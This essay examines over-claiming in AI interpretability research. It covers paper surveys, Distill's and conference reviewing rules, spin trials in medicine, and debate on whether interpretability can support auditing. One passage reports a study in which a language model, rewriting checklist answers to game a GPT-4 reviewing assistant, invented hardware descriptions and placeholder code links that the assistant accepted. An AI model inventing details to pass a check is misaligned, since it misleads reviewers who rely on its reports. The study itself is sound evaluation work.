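Even a paper that includes human tests may have little evidence. Of the 128 papers with such tests, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues also complain that many studies just asked people whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation.

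### The 2026 survey of conference papers

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers. The questions were about what the papers claim to do, not whether they do it well. The main results were:

- 77% claimed a new method as their main contribution.
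- 11% claimed to give a formal definition of interpretability or explainability.
- 56% claimed to test whether their explanations are faithful, meaning true to how the model behaves.
- 11% claimed to have run a user study.
- 76% claimed to demonstrate a concrete downstream impact, such as debugging a model or finding a spurious correlation.

The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be between about 69% and 97%. There was also only about one check per question, so nobody knows how accurate the answers about user studies are. This matters for the low percentages because if no paper had a user study and the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers, the reported rate would still be about 12%.

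The two surveys cover different conferences, so the drop from 22% in the older survey to 11% in this one doesn't show that user studies have become rarer. The older survey included CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and ACL, a language-technology conference. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their questions to 2025 papers from both, they found user studies in 19% of the CVPR papers and 20% of the ACL papers.

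By subtraction, at least 65% of the 617 papers claimed a concrete downstream impact without claiming a user study. This isn't a rate of over-claiming either, because a paper can demonstrate an impact without volunteers, for example by using an explanation to find mislabelled training data, correcting the labels and measuring the improvement. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule, a paper needs a test on people only if it claims that the method helps people. The surveys count the papers that lack such a test, but they don't record how many of those papers made a claim that required one.

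Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used such methods in their own projects, and 26 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Yet 15 said they hadn't known how to check the quality of the explanations, and 8 hadn't checked whether the explanations were correct. The researchers acknowledge that people who found the methods useful may have been more willing to answer. The answers are evidence that practitioners like the methods, which is weaker than evidence that the methods led them to correct conclusions.

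### Promises about future uses

How often interpretability papers over-claim about future uses is unknown, because none of these studies counts proposed uses, such as "auditors could rely on this method". Joshi and colleagues rated papers' claims about the inside of a model. The 2026 survey's question about downstream impact covered only impacts claimed as already demonstrated.

To count over-claims, raters would first need a rule for hedged claims, and their choice of rule could decide the result. The two Distill articles proposed 13 uses, and only one, finding places where a model goes wrong, was supported by a quantitative test. If raters ignored hedges, as in the 2026 study of causal wording, they would flag the other 12 (92%). If they flagged only untested uses stated without a hedge, they would flag two (15%): building confidence in a model and summarising a dataset. They might also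 flag image search, whose wording is ambiguous, for a total of three (23%).

The scale that Sumner and colleagues used for British health news is a better model because it ranks hedged claims below plain ones. A scale for proposed uses could run from "we can imagine" through "could" and "can" to "enables". A separate scale could rate the evidence, from none, through a related tool that already works, to a test with the intended users. Raters would also have to record who is supposed to benefit and when, since a paper can hedge about whether a tool will work and still imply that it will arrive soon.

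The sample should be random and include papers that propose no uses at all, or the count won't show how common such promises are. It should also include papers from another part of machine learning. Without them, a high rate might reflect how computer scientists write in general rather than anything particular to interpretability. Human raters would need to score at least part of the sample independently and report how closely they agreed.

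This would take more papers than anyone has yet rated in this way. Joshi and colleagues scored 185 claims and got an interval about 19 points wide. Halving that width would take roughly four times as many claims, or about 200 papers if each contained as many claims as the papers they scored. Papers may contain fewer proposed uses than claims about results, which would mean rating even more papers.

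## What have reviewers and editors asked of authors?

Before publication, a reviewer can ask authors to use a weaker verb, run another test or label a guess as a guess. The two articles from 2018 and 2019 appeared in a journal with unusually direct rules about this, and several of their authors had helped shape those rules.

### Distill's rules

Distill reviewed submissions on whether they advanced the discussion among researchers, how well they communicated, and their scientific integrity. For integrity, authors had to report accurate results, be open about weaknesses, and "make sure high-level description of work matches the results". This last requirement is aimed at articles whose experiments are sound but whose introduction or conclusion claims more than they show.

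Reviewers worked from a sheet on which Distill had listed eleven questions to score from 1 to 5. Five of them concerned integrity:

- Are the claims well supported, and are the experiments well designed and fairly interpreted?
- Does the article critically evaluate its limitations, and how easily would a lay person understand them?
- How easy would it be to replicate the results, or to show that they are false?
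- Does the article cite relevant work?
- Does the article as a whole show "strong intellectual honesty and scientific hygiene"?

Academic reviewers rarely write notes about lay readers, but this one fits what happened later with the atlas, when every announcement and news report left out its limitations. The atlas article lists them at the end under headings such as "Dependency on hyperparameters", which few journalists would have known how to use.

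A comment under Distill's question about claims welcomes "thoughtful conjecture as long as it is clearly presented as such". This allowed speculation about future tools, but Distill did not define "clearly". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* states once, near the beginning, that its interfaces are speculative. A reviewer could accept this as covering the whole article or ask for a hedge on each sentence, including the unhedged one about making networks "less tedious for users to understand".

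Five other questions were about communication, and in one of them reviewers scored the "Impact of diagrams / interfaces / tools for thought". The sheet also listed new interfaces among the contributions that counted as research. An author could therefore earn credit for a display separately from credit for well-supported claims. This is reasonable in a journal devoted to clear explanation, because a good diagram can help readers even if it presents no new result.

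But "impact" could mean that a diagram helps readers follow the article, or that an interface will help people who work with neural networks. A reviewer can judge the first by reading the article but needs to see a test to judge the second. None of the eleven questions was about tests on users, so an article could score highly for the impact of an interface that only its makers had tried. The sheet also had no rule for combining the scores, so the editor had to decide whether a striking display could make up for a weakly supported claim.

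Distill thanked eight people by name for feedback on the sheet, including Chris Olah, Shan Carter and Ludwig Schubert, who worked on both articles, and Arvind Satyanarayan, who worked on the first. These four must have known the standard well, but they also designed interfaces themselves while helping to decide how much credit such work should earn.

### Public reviews and acting editors

Distill handled reviews on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Authors could keep a submission private during review, but the whole record became public when the article was published. If an article was rejected, its authors chose whether to release the reviews. Readers could therefore see what reviewers had asked of successful authors, but usually not which claims had led to a rejection.

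Review at Distill continued after publication. Any reader could open an issue about an article, and if its authors didn't address a significant issue, Distill could display it in the margin. A correction in the margin has an advantage over one in a later paper because people see it while they read the claim.

Olah and Carter were editors of Distill as well as authors, which gave them an obvious conflict of interest. In their farewell announcement, the journal's editors wrote that they wanted to share their own work "in a way that is not seen as corrupt". Distill's final policy barred editors from taking any part in reviewing their own papers. They had to choose an acting editor from the relevant research community who was at arm's length from the authors, and to name that person publicly if the article was published. The policy also described prior relationships between editors and authors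 as inevitable in a small field, and required editors to disclose them.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the conflicted editors' own journal still picks the substitute. The public record partly makes up for this by letting outsiders check who handled a paper and what the reviewers wrote.

Distill reviewed its earliest articles informally and added its procedure for choosing acting editors in a revision of its policy, so the final rules may not all have applied in 2018. Justin Gilmer was nevertheless acting editor for the 2018 article, as Phillip Isola was for the 2019 article. Qiqi Yan, Guillaume Alain and an anonymous reviewer wrote the three review reports on the 2018 article, and David Bau and two anonymous reviewers wrote the three on the 2019 article.

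The named reviewers knew the methods well and were unusually able to judge the proposal for painting. Yan had co-written a paper on attribution that the 2018 article cites. Bau had led the work behind "GAN painting", an existing tool that *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares with its own painting proposal. Isola had worked on programs that turn sketches and other images into pictures.

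### What conferences and other journals require

Most interpretability papers appear elsewhere, under rules written for machine learning in general. The wording below for NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences in the field, is from 2025. TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) is an online journal, and ACL Rolling Review is the shared reviewing service for the main conferences on language technology.

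| Venue | Requirement | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | The main claims in the abstract and introduction must "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope" | Authors, in a checklist that reviewers see |
| TMLR | Claims must be "supported by accurate, convincing and clear evidence" | Reviewers and the editor |
| ICML | Claims must be "supported by clear and convincing evidence"; if not, which ones are problematic, and why? | Reviewers, on the review form |
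| ACL Rolling Review | The paper must have a section headed "Limitations", which does not count towards the page limit | Authors; a paper without one can be rejected unread |

NeurIPS has the rule most relevant to proposed uses. Its guidance allows authors to give aspirational goals as motivation if it is "clear that these goals are not attained by the paper". Under that condition, an author may, for example, open with the hope that auditors will one day inspect models before release. The guidance also asks that claims reflect how far the results can be expected to generalise. A paper that studied one image network but made claims about neural networks in general would not meet this requirement.

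Authors can meet TMLR's criterion by adding evidence or by claiming less. The journal's other main criterion is only that some of its readers would be interested in the findings. This makes authors less tempted to overclaim, since a modest result can qualify even if it is described modestly. They have more reason to exaggerate when a conference accepts a limited share of submissions and also scores their significance.

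The ICML question is more useful in practice than the others because reviewers have to name the problematic claims, so authors know which sentences to fix. A low score for "soundness" could have many causes.

Limitations sections address a different problem, which is that authors who admit a weakness can lose space and goodwill. ACL Rolling Review does not count the limitations section towards the page limit, and NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. But the section may be several pages away from the claim it limits, as it was in the atlas article, and a paper can include one and still claim too much in its abstract.

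All these rules concern whether authors' claims match their findings. None requires authors to say how likely a proposed use is, how soon it might arrive, or whether anyone has tested it on the people it is meant for. A proposal worded with "could" is acceptable nearly everywhere. That is probably right for speculation in a closing section, but less satisfactory when the proposed use is the main reason given for the research, because reviewers are then judging the work partly by a benefit that authors don't have to defend.

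### Lipton and Steinhardt on explanation and speculation

Lipton and Steinhardt want authors to keep explanation and speculation visibly separate, and they cite the "Motivation" section of the dropout paper as a model. They also suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or to get a system to work. If not, the explanation is still a guess, and authors should present it as one.

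The test works well on interpretability papers because they often produce explanations. Carter and colleagues passed it when they used the atlas to predict the baseball patch's effect before trying the patch. They gave their reading of the fireboat map as an example of how people can gain confidence in a model, but they made no prediction from it.

Lipton and Steinhardt advise reviewers to ask whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. Suppose two teams submit the same new display, but only one tests it with users, and that team reports finding no benefit. A reviewer who marks that team down for the result rewards the other for not testing. Under this rule, the reviewer should prefer the paper with the test, since it contains everything in the other paper plus a useful finding.

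### Hypotheses that could turn out wrong

Leavitt and Morcos, writing about interpretability in particular, mainly ask authors to state a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. They begin with the claim that neurons selective for particular features are "the foundation" of how networks function, and observe that nobody could say what would count against it. The claim that such neurons exist is testable, but confirming it shows little about whether the network needs them. The versions they consider better predict how much accuracy should fall when a researcher switches those neurons off, and compare this with a rival prediction.

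The same steps can improve a claim about people. Take the 2018 article's claim that grouping neurons makes it less tedious for users to understand a network:

1. *Untestable:* "Grouped displays give people a better understanding of networks."
2. *Testable but weak:* "Some people find the grouped display helpful."
3. *Better:* "People who see groups predict the network's answer correctly more often than people who see single channels."
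4. *Strong:* "They also do better than people who see only photographs that excite the same units. If they don't, the benefit comes from having examples and not from the display."

The third version could fail, and so would tell a reader something if it succeeded. The fourth also tests the most likely alternative explanation.

Leavitt and Morcos recommend that researchers who work with pictures be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels: "one should question their 'wow'". In practice this means showing where a chosen example lies among all the others, or comparing it with a baseline. They cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and others, which compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps from networks whose parameters had been reset to random values. Many methods produced nearly identical maps for both, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned in training.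 Most of the study's conclusions needed only this randomisation and a standard measure of correlation, so authors could run such a check without much extra work.

Reviewers and editors also want numbers wherever possible, because researchers who inspect pictures by eye can easily see what they expect. If a method is supposed to help people, they want a controlled experiment with people. They cite two such experiments on saliency maps. In one, the maps did not improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about images, and in the other, the maps helped only slightly.

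An editor couldn't apply all of this to every paper. Leavitt and Morcos accept that some methods resist measurement and that existing techniques can't test some hypotheses. For example, switching off selective neurons in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to develop them, because it learned with them present. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos had to devise a way to discourage such neurons during training, and they found that networks mostly did well without them. They also accept using a method only to generate ideas that researchers then test by other means. A reviewer following their advice could accept an exploratory paper, but would ask for a description of the experiment that should come next.

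### Matching causal words to experiments

Joshi and colleagues followed their pilot count of causal wording with a checklist for matching each claim to its evidence. In short, the paper advises authors to state the exact quantity they are trying to measure, the changes they made to the model to measure it, and the rival explanations their evidence cannot rule out. The table gives some common mismatches, with invented draft sentences in the first column.

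| Sentence in a draft | What the experiment supports | What would support the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the circuit behind the behaviour." | Changing this circuit changes the behaviour | Ruling out other circuits that could produce it |
| "The model computes with this concept." | A probe can read the concept from the activations | Changing the concept in the activations and seeing the answer change as predicted |
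| "The model has a variable for honesty." | Adding a certain direction to the activations makes answers more honest | Showing that the direction works on new kinds of text and affects little else |
| "The mechanism explains the model's refusals." | It affects refusals on the prompts in the test | Testing it on prompts from other sources |

Careful experimenters often get the first row wrong. Suppose a model can reach an answer by either of two routes. Repairing one route in a damaged run will restore the right answer, but the model might give the same answer by the other route. A researcher who overlooks this may conclude that the repaired route is the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, by restoring the component in a damaged run and by damaging it in a normal one. Even together, these tests can't rule out further routes.

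The last row matters most for proposed uses. Anyone who suggests that auditors could use a method is predicting that it will work on models and inputs the paper did not study. Under these rules, authors would have to state what they expect to carry over and why.

Nanda and others would instead judge a method by how well it does on chosen tasks. Joshi and colleagues accept that such success may be enough for exploration, but argue that it supports broader conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on those tasks and fail elsewhere. Their example is probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed on new data. Both sides ask authors for much the same thing here, a test on data unlike the data used to develop the method.

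The checklist helps an author choose between "predicts", "affects" and "computes". It is less useful for "could assist auditors", which is a claim about people and institutions as well as a model.

### A plan for continuous review

Even sound reviewing before publication can miss a conflict between papers, because a reviewer who sees only one of them cannot detect it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a network. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

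Differences in method can matter a great deal. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on an altered prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the original prompt, and measures the change:

Δ = F(altered run with the component restored) − F(altered run)

Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of F, the measure of how well the model does, can reverse the ranking of components. For example, a hypothetical model chooses between "Paris", "Rome" and "Oslo". In the altered run, all three have a raw score of 0, so each has a probability of one third.

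| Component restored | Scores for Paris, Rome, Oslo | Lead of Paris over Rome | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, −4, 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| B | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.79 |

A matters twice as much as B when measured by the lead over Rome, but B raises the probability by about 0.45 and A raises it by 0.16. Two teams could therefore truthfully name different components as the "most important", and a reader would need to know which measure each team had used.

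Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Martian, propose a three-part system to run alongside peer review. The first part is a shared platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts, criticisms and results too small for a paper, and could revise them at any time. This material is now scattered across social media, forums and chat servers, where it is easily lost. In the second part, the community would turn lessons from the platform into guidelines. To prevent cherry-picking, for instance, researchers would evaluate a method on random or complete data and report the negative cases. The third part is a way to trace each claim to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on.

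That tracing would suit *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Its closing hope for human oversight depends on trustworthy interfaces. Those depend on units having a consistent meaning from one image to another, and the evidence for this was the authors' own inspection of example images and visualisations for one network. The article includes each step, but readers have to connect them themselves. A list of the steps would immediately show how much the hope for oversight depends on that inspection.

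Distill's open issues and margin notes had already provided a form of continuous review, but only for Distill's own articles. The new plan would cover a whole field, and it depends on people volunteering for work that brings them little credit. Lan and colleagues recognise that the platform would be of little use if few people took part. They take encouragement from other disciplines with shared standards, including a minimum list of details that biologists report for certain gene experiments and a scheme for grading medical evidence.

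They are cautious about their own idea. They want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and they don't want anyone to rely on the system until researchers have tried it out and refined it. Above all, they don't want a completed checklist to be treated as proof that a study is sound, because this would create a false sense of rigour and could make an over-claiming paper look credible.

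### Labelling the status of a result

Authors can also tell readers how much confidence to place in a whole document. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of short notes from the company's interpretability team, begins by asking readers to treat the results like those of a colleague sharing preliminary thoughts for a few minutes at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The crosscoder note of the same year includes a similar request.

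A label like this lets researchers publish ideas early without claiming that they are settled. It can also make a more formal paper easier to correct. One of the notes in Anthropic's collection returns to the features from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published two months earlier. The paper had mostly checked whether a concept was present when its feature was active. The note examines whether the feature is active when the concept is present, which shows how much an auditor relying on the feature would miss. The team had a language model search 160,000 snippets of text for each of four concepts. The search found too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to measure. For the other three, the team reports that the features did not perfectly match the loose concepts the paper had assigned to them, and that several features together may represent a broad topic.

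But a single label covers very different notes. The same collection includes Olah's speculation that most features may be too rare ever to find, and practical advice on reproducing an old result. Readers have to work out for themselves which deserves more confidence. In one essay, Olah adds that he is "not at all confident" that its definitions will last. A warning like this is more useful than the general one because it is close to the claim, so somebody who copies out the paragraph is more likely to include it.

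### The rules applied to the "palette of concepts"

The painting proposal in the atlas article shows how the rules differ in practice. Carter and colleagues first compare an atlas to an "alphabet" that a machine has learned, whose letters are "simple, atomic concepts". They "can imagine a tool" for composing images from these letters, in which a person dips a brush into a "tree" activation. They add that programs such as DeepDream have shown that it is "entirely possible" for a classifier to generate images.

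| Rule | Does the passage need a change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distill, on conjecture | No | The authors use "imagine" for each step of the proposal |
| Distill, on high-level descriptions | Yes | The "alphabet" does not match what an atlas contains |
| NeurIPS, on aspirational goals | No, though a plain statement would help | Few readers would think that the tool existed |
| TMLR and ICML, on evidence | Yes | Nothing in the article supports "atomic" |
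| ACL Rolling Review, on limitations | No | The article has a limitations section |
| Lipton and Steinhardt | Yes | An established fact about DeepDream runs into a guess about painting |
| Leavitt and Morcos | Yes, if the proposal is to be a hypothesis | The authors name no result that would count against it |
| Joshi and colleagues | Yes | The "alphabet" implies that the network itself builds images from these units |

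The sentence about the alphabet, which describes the atlas rather than proposing a use for it, fails most often. Each cell of an atlas is an average of many activations, so there is no reason to think it is a basic part of anything. The article also contradicts itself. In the introduction, single neurons are like letters and an atlas shows how they commonly combine, as letters do in words, but in the conclusion the contents of the atlas are the letters. According to the article's own limitations section, atlases help little with new combinations, which are what a painter would want to make.

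A reviewer who applied all the rules might ask for this version:

> "An activation atlas shows combinations of neurons that often occur together. We can imagine a person using it as a palette, placing a 'tree' activation in one part of a grid while a program optimises an image to match. Other programs have generated images from classifiers, but we have not built this tool, and atlases reveal little about how concepts combine. A first test would be whether viewers find the tree where the user placed it more often than when we shuffle the grid."

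The revision can keep the brush, the tree and the "palette of concepts". It replaces the alphabet, moves a limitation next to the idea it affects, and adds a test that the tool could fail. Only Leavitt and Morcos's advice requires such a test, and an editor might reasonably accept a section on future work without it.

The article's unhedged claim about the fireboat map and confidence in models would need more revision under the same rules, because it breaks Distill's rule on conjecture as well as the rules on evidence. An acceptable version would be: "Studying such maps might help people judge how far to trust a model, but we have not tested whether the map of a faulty model looks any different."

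## Do these rules work, and can caution go too far?

There is little evidence on whether such rules change what authors write. NeurIPS has studied its own checklists without control groups. The most direct randomised trial of an instruction against overstatement was in medicine.

### The NeurIPS checklists

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the three parts of the reproducibility programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The conference expected researchers to release the code for accepted papers but did not require it, volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers, and all authors had to fill in a checklist about details such as error bars.

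The clearest change was in the release of code. Fewer than half of the accepted papers came with code in 2018, compared with 74.4% in 2019. The policy may explain part of the increase, but the practice was spreading anyway. ICML, which only encouraged authors to submit code, reached 67% that year.

The results for the checklist are harder to interpret. 34% of reviewers said its answers had helped them evaluate a paper. Some answers were also doubtful. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. Pineau and colleagues report no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers. They name over-claiming as one cause of unreliable research, but the change they could measure best was in whether papers linked to code. That is much easier to check than whether an abstract claims too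 much, which takes judgement to decide.

By 2024 the checklist included a question on whether the claims in the abstract and introduction matched the paper. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered authors an assistant built on GPT-4, described in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. It took a paper and the author's answers to the 15 checklist questions, commented on each answer and marked it as fine or needing improvement. Authors used it voluntarily before submitting, and reviewers never saw the output.

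The assistant received 234 submissions, some of them repeats. Of the 63 people who completed surveys before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. Few of those changes concerned claims. Of the 35 survey responses that described specific changes, 14 were about fuller justifications for checklist answers, and at most two mentioned improving the abstract or introduction. The marks also did not help authors decide what mattered most, because the assistant marked at least 8 of the 15 answers in every submission as needing improvement, and 12 or more in over half of them. Some of the advice was wrong. For example, one author reported that the assistant treated the research as involving human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability".

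Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could game the assistant. They had a second language model rewrite the authors' justifications over three rounds of feedback without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some cases the second model invented a description of the hardware or a placeholder web address for the code, and the assistant accepted both.

This study tested the assistant, so it doesn't show that the checklist is useless. An author who reads the question about claims may tone down an abstract without the assistant's help, and neither study would have detected that. But the gaming experiment shows why a conference can't treat a completed checklist as evidence. The answers are also claims, and somebody has to check them against the paper.

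### Editing against spin in medicine

Medical researchers call a similar problem "spin". Ghannad (2021), in *Suboptimal reporting practices in biomedical research*, describes it as reporting that, intentionally or not, does not faithfully reflect the findings and could affect readers' impression of them.

Ghannad and colleagues tested whether giving authors short instructions about spin would reduce it in manuscripts submitted to BMJ Open, a medical journal. They randomly divided 184 manuscripts into two groups. Authors in one group received the instructions with the reviewers' comments, and authors in the other received only the comments. The journal invited revisions of 108 manuscripts, 54 from each group. Assessors who did not know each manuscript's group looked for spin in the conclusion of the revised abstract. They found it in 31 manuscripts (57%) from the group with instructions and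 34 (63%) from the other.

The difference of 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 24 points to an increase of 13, so a moderate benefit is possible but a very large one is unlikely. A summary published by the BMJ group is titled *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature*, which is fair because the intervention left spin in more than half of the abstracts.

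More specific criticism seems to work better. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* (Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) examines reports to the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder of health research. PCORI must publish a final report on every project it funds, so its editors can't reject a report, but they can keep sending it back for revision. Reviewers or editors objected to spin in 55 of 64 reports. Report authors dealt with the objections in 47 of those cases, 38 times by changing the report and 9 times by giving a good reason not to.

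The study had no comparison group of unreviewed reports, so its title makes a stronger causal claim than its design can fully support. Still, it is hard to see why else so many authors would have made the changes reviewers had just requested. More seriously, the raters did not check whether the final reports were free of spin. They counted an objection as addressed even when an author added the requested caveat to the discussion but left it out of the abstract.

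The corrections also had little effect outside the reports. The objections applied to 44 journal articles from the same projects, and 27 of them contained the same spin. Many of these articles had appeared before the authors received PCORI's comments, but spin was almost as common in articles accepted afterwards (58%) as in earlier ones (63%). Authors could thus correct a claim in a long report that few people read and leave it in the article their colleagues would cite.

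Ordinary journal review also improves some abstracts. HealthDay (2025) reports a study of 496 clinical trials submitted to the New England Journal of Medicine in 2022 and later published there or elsewhere. By publication, 59% of the abstracts had improved, and the conclusion had changed most often. However, *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which reviewers missed spin in nearly 80% of papers, and 15% of reviewers asked authors to add some.

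These results only partly apply to interpretability. Clinical trials normally name their main outcome in advance, so an assessor can compare the conclusion with it. Interpretability papers usually don't, and both people and language models have agreed poorly on how strong their claims are. The medical studies also concern claims about results, whereas a proposed use is a claim about the future. The contrast between a general reminder and an objection to a particular passage is more likely to carry over because it depends less on the subject, though this is tentative because BMJ Open and PCORI differ in many other ways. That contrast still favours ICML's practice of asking reviewers which claims are problematic.

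### What close editing cost Distill

Specific criticism takes time, and the journal Distill gave its authors a lot of such criticism. In July 2021 it began a one-year hiatus that its editors said they might extend indefinitely. They explained in their announcement that they were volunteers with other jobs and had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping with diagrams, writing and scientific communication. They later did less for each article, but several of them burned out and reviews became slower.

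They also describe a conflict between helping authors and judging their work. An editor who had spent weeks helping an author might then have to reject the article. Some editors helped so much that authors offered them co-authorship, which would have disqualified them as independent judges. The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose. They had hoped it would give interactive articles academic credit, but they concluded that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared and that conservative ones were not persuaded.

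The editors do not blame the closure on their rules about claims, and most of the 50 hours went on other things. Still, their experience shows how much time close editing takes. NeurIPS accepted about 1,400 papers in 2019. At 50 hours each, editing them all would take 70,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person.

The announcement suggests an approach that would take less work. Distill's editors had found that reviewers put in far more effort when they felt a paper mattered to the community, and the editors suspected that review would work better if it focused on important and controversial papers. A journal checking promises about future uses could similarly focus on the few sentences that other people are likely to repeat.

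### Failures reported too broadly

A rule against over-claiming can push authors towards under-claiming. Bowman's main example in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* is a 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested systems that answer questions about a passage of text. They added to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but didn't change the answer. For a question about a quarterback in one championship, for instance, they might add a sentence about a different quarterback in a different championship. The average score of 16 published systems fell from 75% to 36%.

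Those 16 systems did fail the test, but Bowman shows that later papers cited their failure as evidence about language technology in general, although newer models did much better on the same test. He believes researchers often play down their field's successes in reaction to hype, and that this does harm in two ways. People who notice the error may stop trusting researchers' warnings about current systems, such as biased software for screening job applicants. And people who believe the technology barely works will not prepare for the effects of better versions.

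Interpretability methods have also been underrated, as when earlier work underestimated how well activation oracles detect flattery. Similarly, someone who cites the poor scores for synthetic pictures as proof that "interpretability doesn't work" is dismissing a whole field based on tests of single units in image networks.

Bowman wants researchers to state which systems failed, on what test and when. Authors who over-claim lack the same discipline, so his argument doesn't support bolder promises. It does show that a rule can be one-sided. If reviewers check only for claims that are too strong, authors can always satisfy them by adding "may". Once every sentence contains "may", readers can't tell a use that passed a controlled test from an untested idea. Reviewers should therefore also tell authors when the evidence supports a stronger statement.

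### Tests that come too early

In human–computer interaction, the study of how people use software and devices, reviewers had come to expect a user test in almost every paper. Saul Greenberg and Bill Buxton object to this in *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)* (2008). They accept that testing is often valuable, but argue that testing too early can kill a new idea. Early versions are awkward to use, so a test may measure that awkwardness rather than the idea's value. Users also tend to prefer what they already know, and a society may take years to discover what an invention is good for. One of their examples is the Memex, a desk for storing and linking documents that Vannevar Bush described in 1945. Bush never built it, so nobody could test it on users, but it influenced later work on linked documents.

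The objection applies rather well to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. If its reviewers had insisted on comparing its displays with a page of photographs, the photographs might well have done better, judging by the later experiments. An editor who judged the article by that result might have rejected it, along with the method of grouping activations that Goodfire adapted for its painting tool seven years later.

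But although this is a reason not to make publication depend on the result of a test, it doesn't justify claiming a benefit that authors haven't measured. Olah and colleagues wrote that grouping makes it "less tedious for users" to understand a network. They would not have needed a test if they had written that they themselves found it less tedious.

Greenberg and Buxton also criticise many of the tests that researchers do run. A common kind compares a new design with an old one on a task that suits the new design, which shows only that the new design does better in at least one situation. They would prefer tests that the idea has a real chance of failing, which is consistent with Leavitt and Morcos's advice. More user studies would therefore not necessarily bring better evidence.

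The danger they describe also seems remote in this field at present. They were writing about reviewers who demanded too many user tests, whereas the surveys of explainable AI found such tests in at most 22% of papers. And once inventors recommend a method to auditors, they can no longer excuse the lack of a test by calling the method an early idea, because they are asking people to rely on it.

### Hopes that attract effort

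Another argument for tolerance is that exploratory research needs researchers, who are drawn to it by what it might lead to. A paper that presented only pictures of dog snouts, and didn't mention the hope of overseeing powerful AI systems, might attract fewer of them. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online debate among AI safety researchers, one participant defends spending some resources on very speculative bets, even without a clear account of how they would succeed. The participant adds that many researchers need not think about usefulness at all, as long as some people do.

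Ryan Greenblatt, a sceptic in the debate, proposes a standard that leaves room for such bets. He thinks a line of research should ideally either be tied to evidence, most easily by being useful for some task and improving at it over time, or come with a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. He is concerned about research with neither, but he does not ask researchers for a detailed plan that works backwards from a final goal.

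The second option is demanding, as one defence of mechanistic interpretability shows. Defenders may admit that current explanations are poor but blame superposition, where a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units. They argue that solving superposition would improve the explanations. Sceptics accept that this is coherent, but point out that it differs from saying that current results look promising. Anyone who relies on this defence has to argue that superposition is the main obstacle and that researchers can overcome it.

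The participants also disagree about how much of a model an explanation must cover. One way to measure this is to take a crippled version of the model, replace part of it with the researchers' explanation, and see how much of the lost performance returns. The sceptics argue that an explanation of GPT-4 might need to recover about 99%. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model, is most of the way to GPT-4 on this measure, so an explanation that recovered 90% might cover only abilities that weaker models already had and miss the ones that make GPT-4 worth worrying about. Others reply that the important differences may lie in a few places where the stronger model succeeds and the weaker one fails, so researchers could explain those without accounting for 99% of the performance.

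Neither side settles the question, but the exchange is much more useful than the claim that a method "could help with auditing". It includes a number, a reason for it and a way the reason might be wrong, so other researchers can work on the disagreement.

The painting proposal in the atlas article met Greenblatt's standard because it came with reasons to expect that it would work, but the claim about building confidence in a model failed it, having neither a test nor an argument to support it.

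A weakness of the standard is that "clear" is a matter of opinion, and enthusiasts can nearly always produce an argument. A reviewer can make it stricter by asking authors which step they are least sure of. The sceptical opening statement in the debate adds another safeguard, which is that somebody must eventually compare interpretability with other methods. On that condition, it supports funding interpretability for a while even if the other methods do better, as a government might subsidise a young industry.

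### What a rule has to do

A rule against over-claiming should govern how authors word a proposed use, but leave them free to propose it. If an abstract gives helping auditors as the reason for the research, the authors should have to state, next to that sentence, whether anyone has tried this use, why they expect it to work, and which simpler method it would have to beat. An editor should not count the answer "Nobody has tried it" against the paper. The rule should require more of authors when their claims need more trust from readers.

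Reviewers would have to quote the sentence they object to, since a general reminder achieved so little at BMJ Open. They could keep the work manageable by checking only the promises in the title, abstract and conclusion. Authors should also carry any correction over to their blog posts and press releases, because the PCORI articles show how easily a claim corrected in one place can remain in another.

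A large conference could test such a rule by applying it to a random half of a sample of papers. If about 60% of papers over-claimed without the rule, as in the BMJ Open trial, the conference would need roughly 170 papers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. A conference that received 6,743 submissions in 2019 could easily supply that many, although the raters would first have to agree on what counts as an over-claim.

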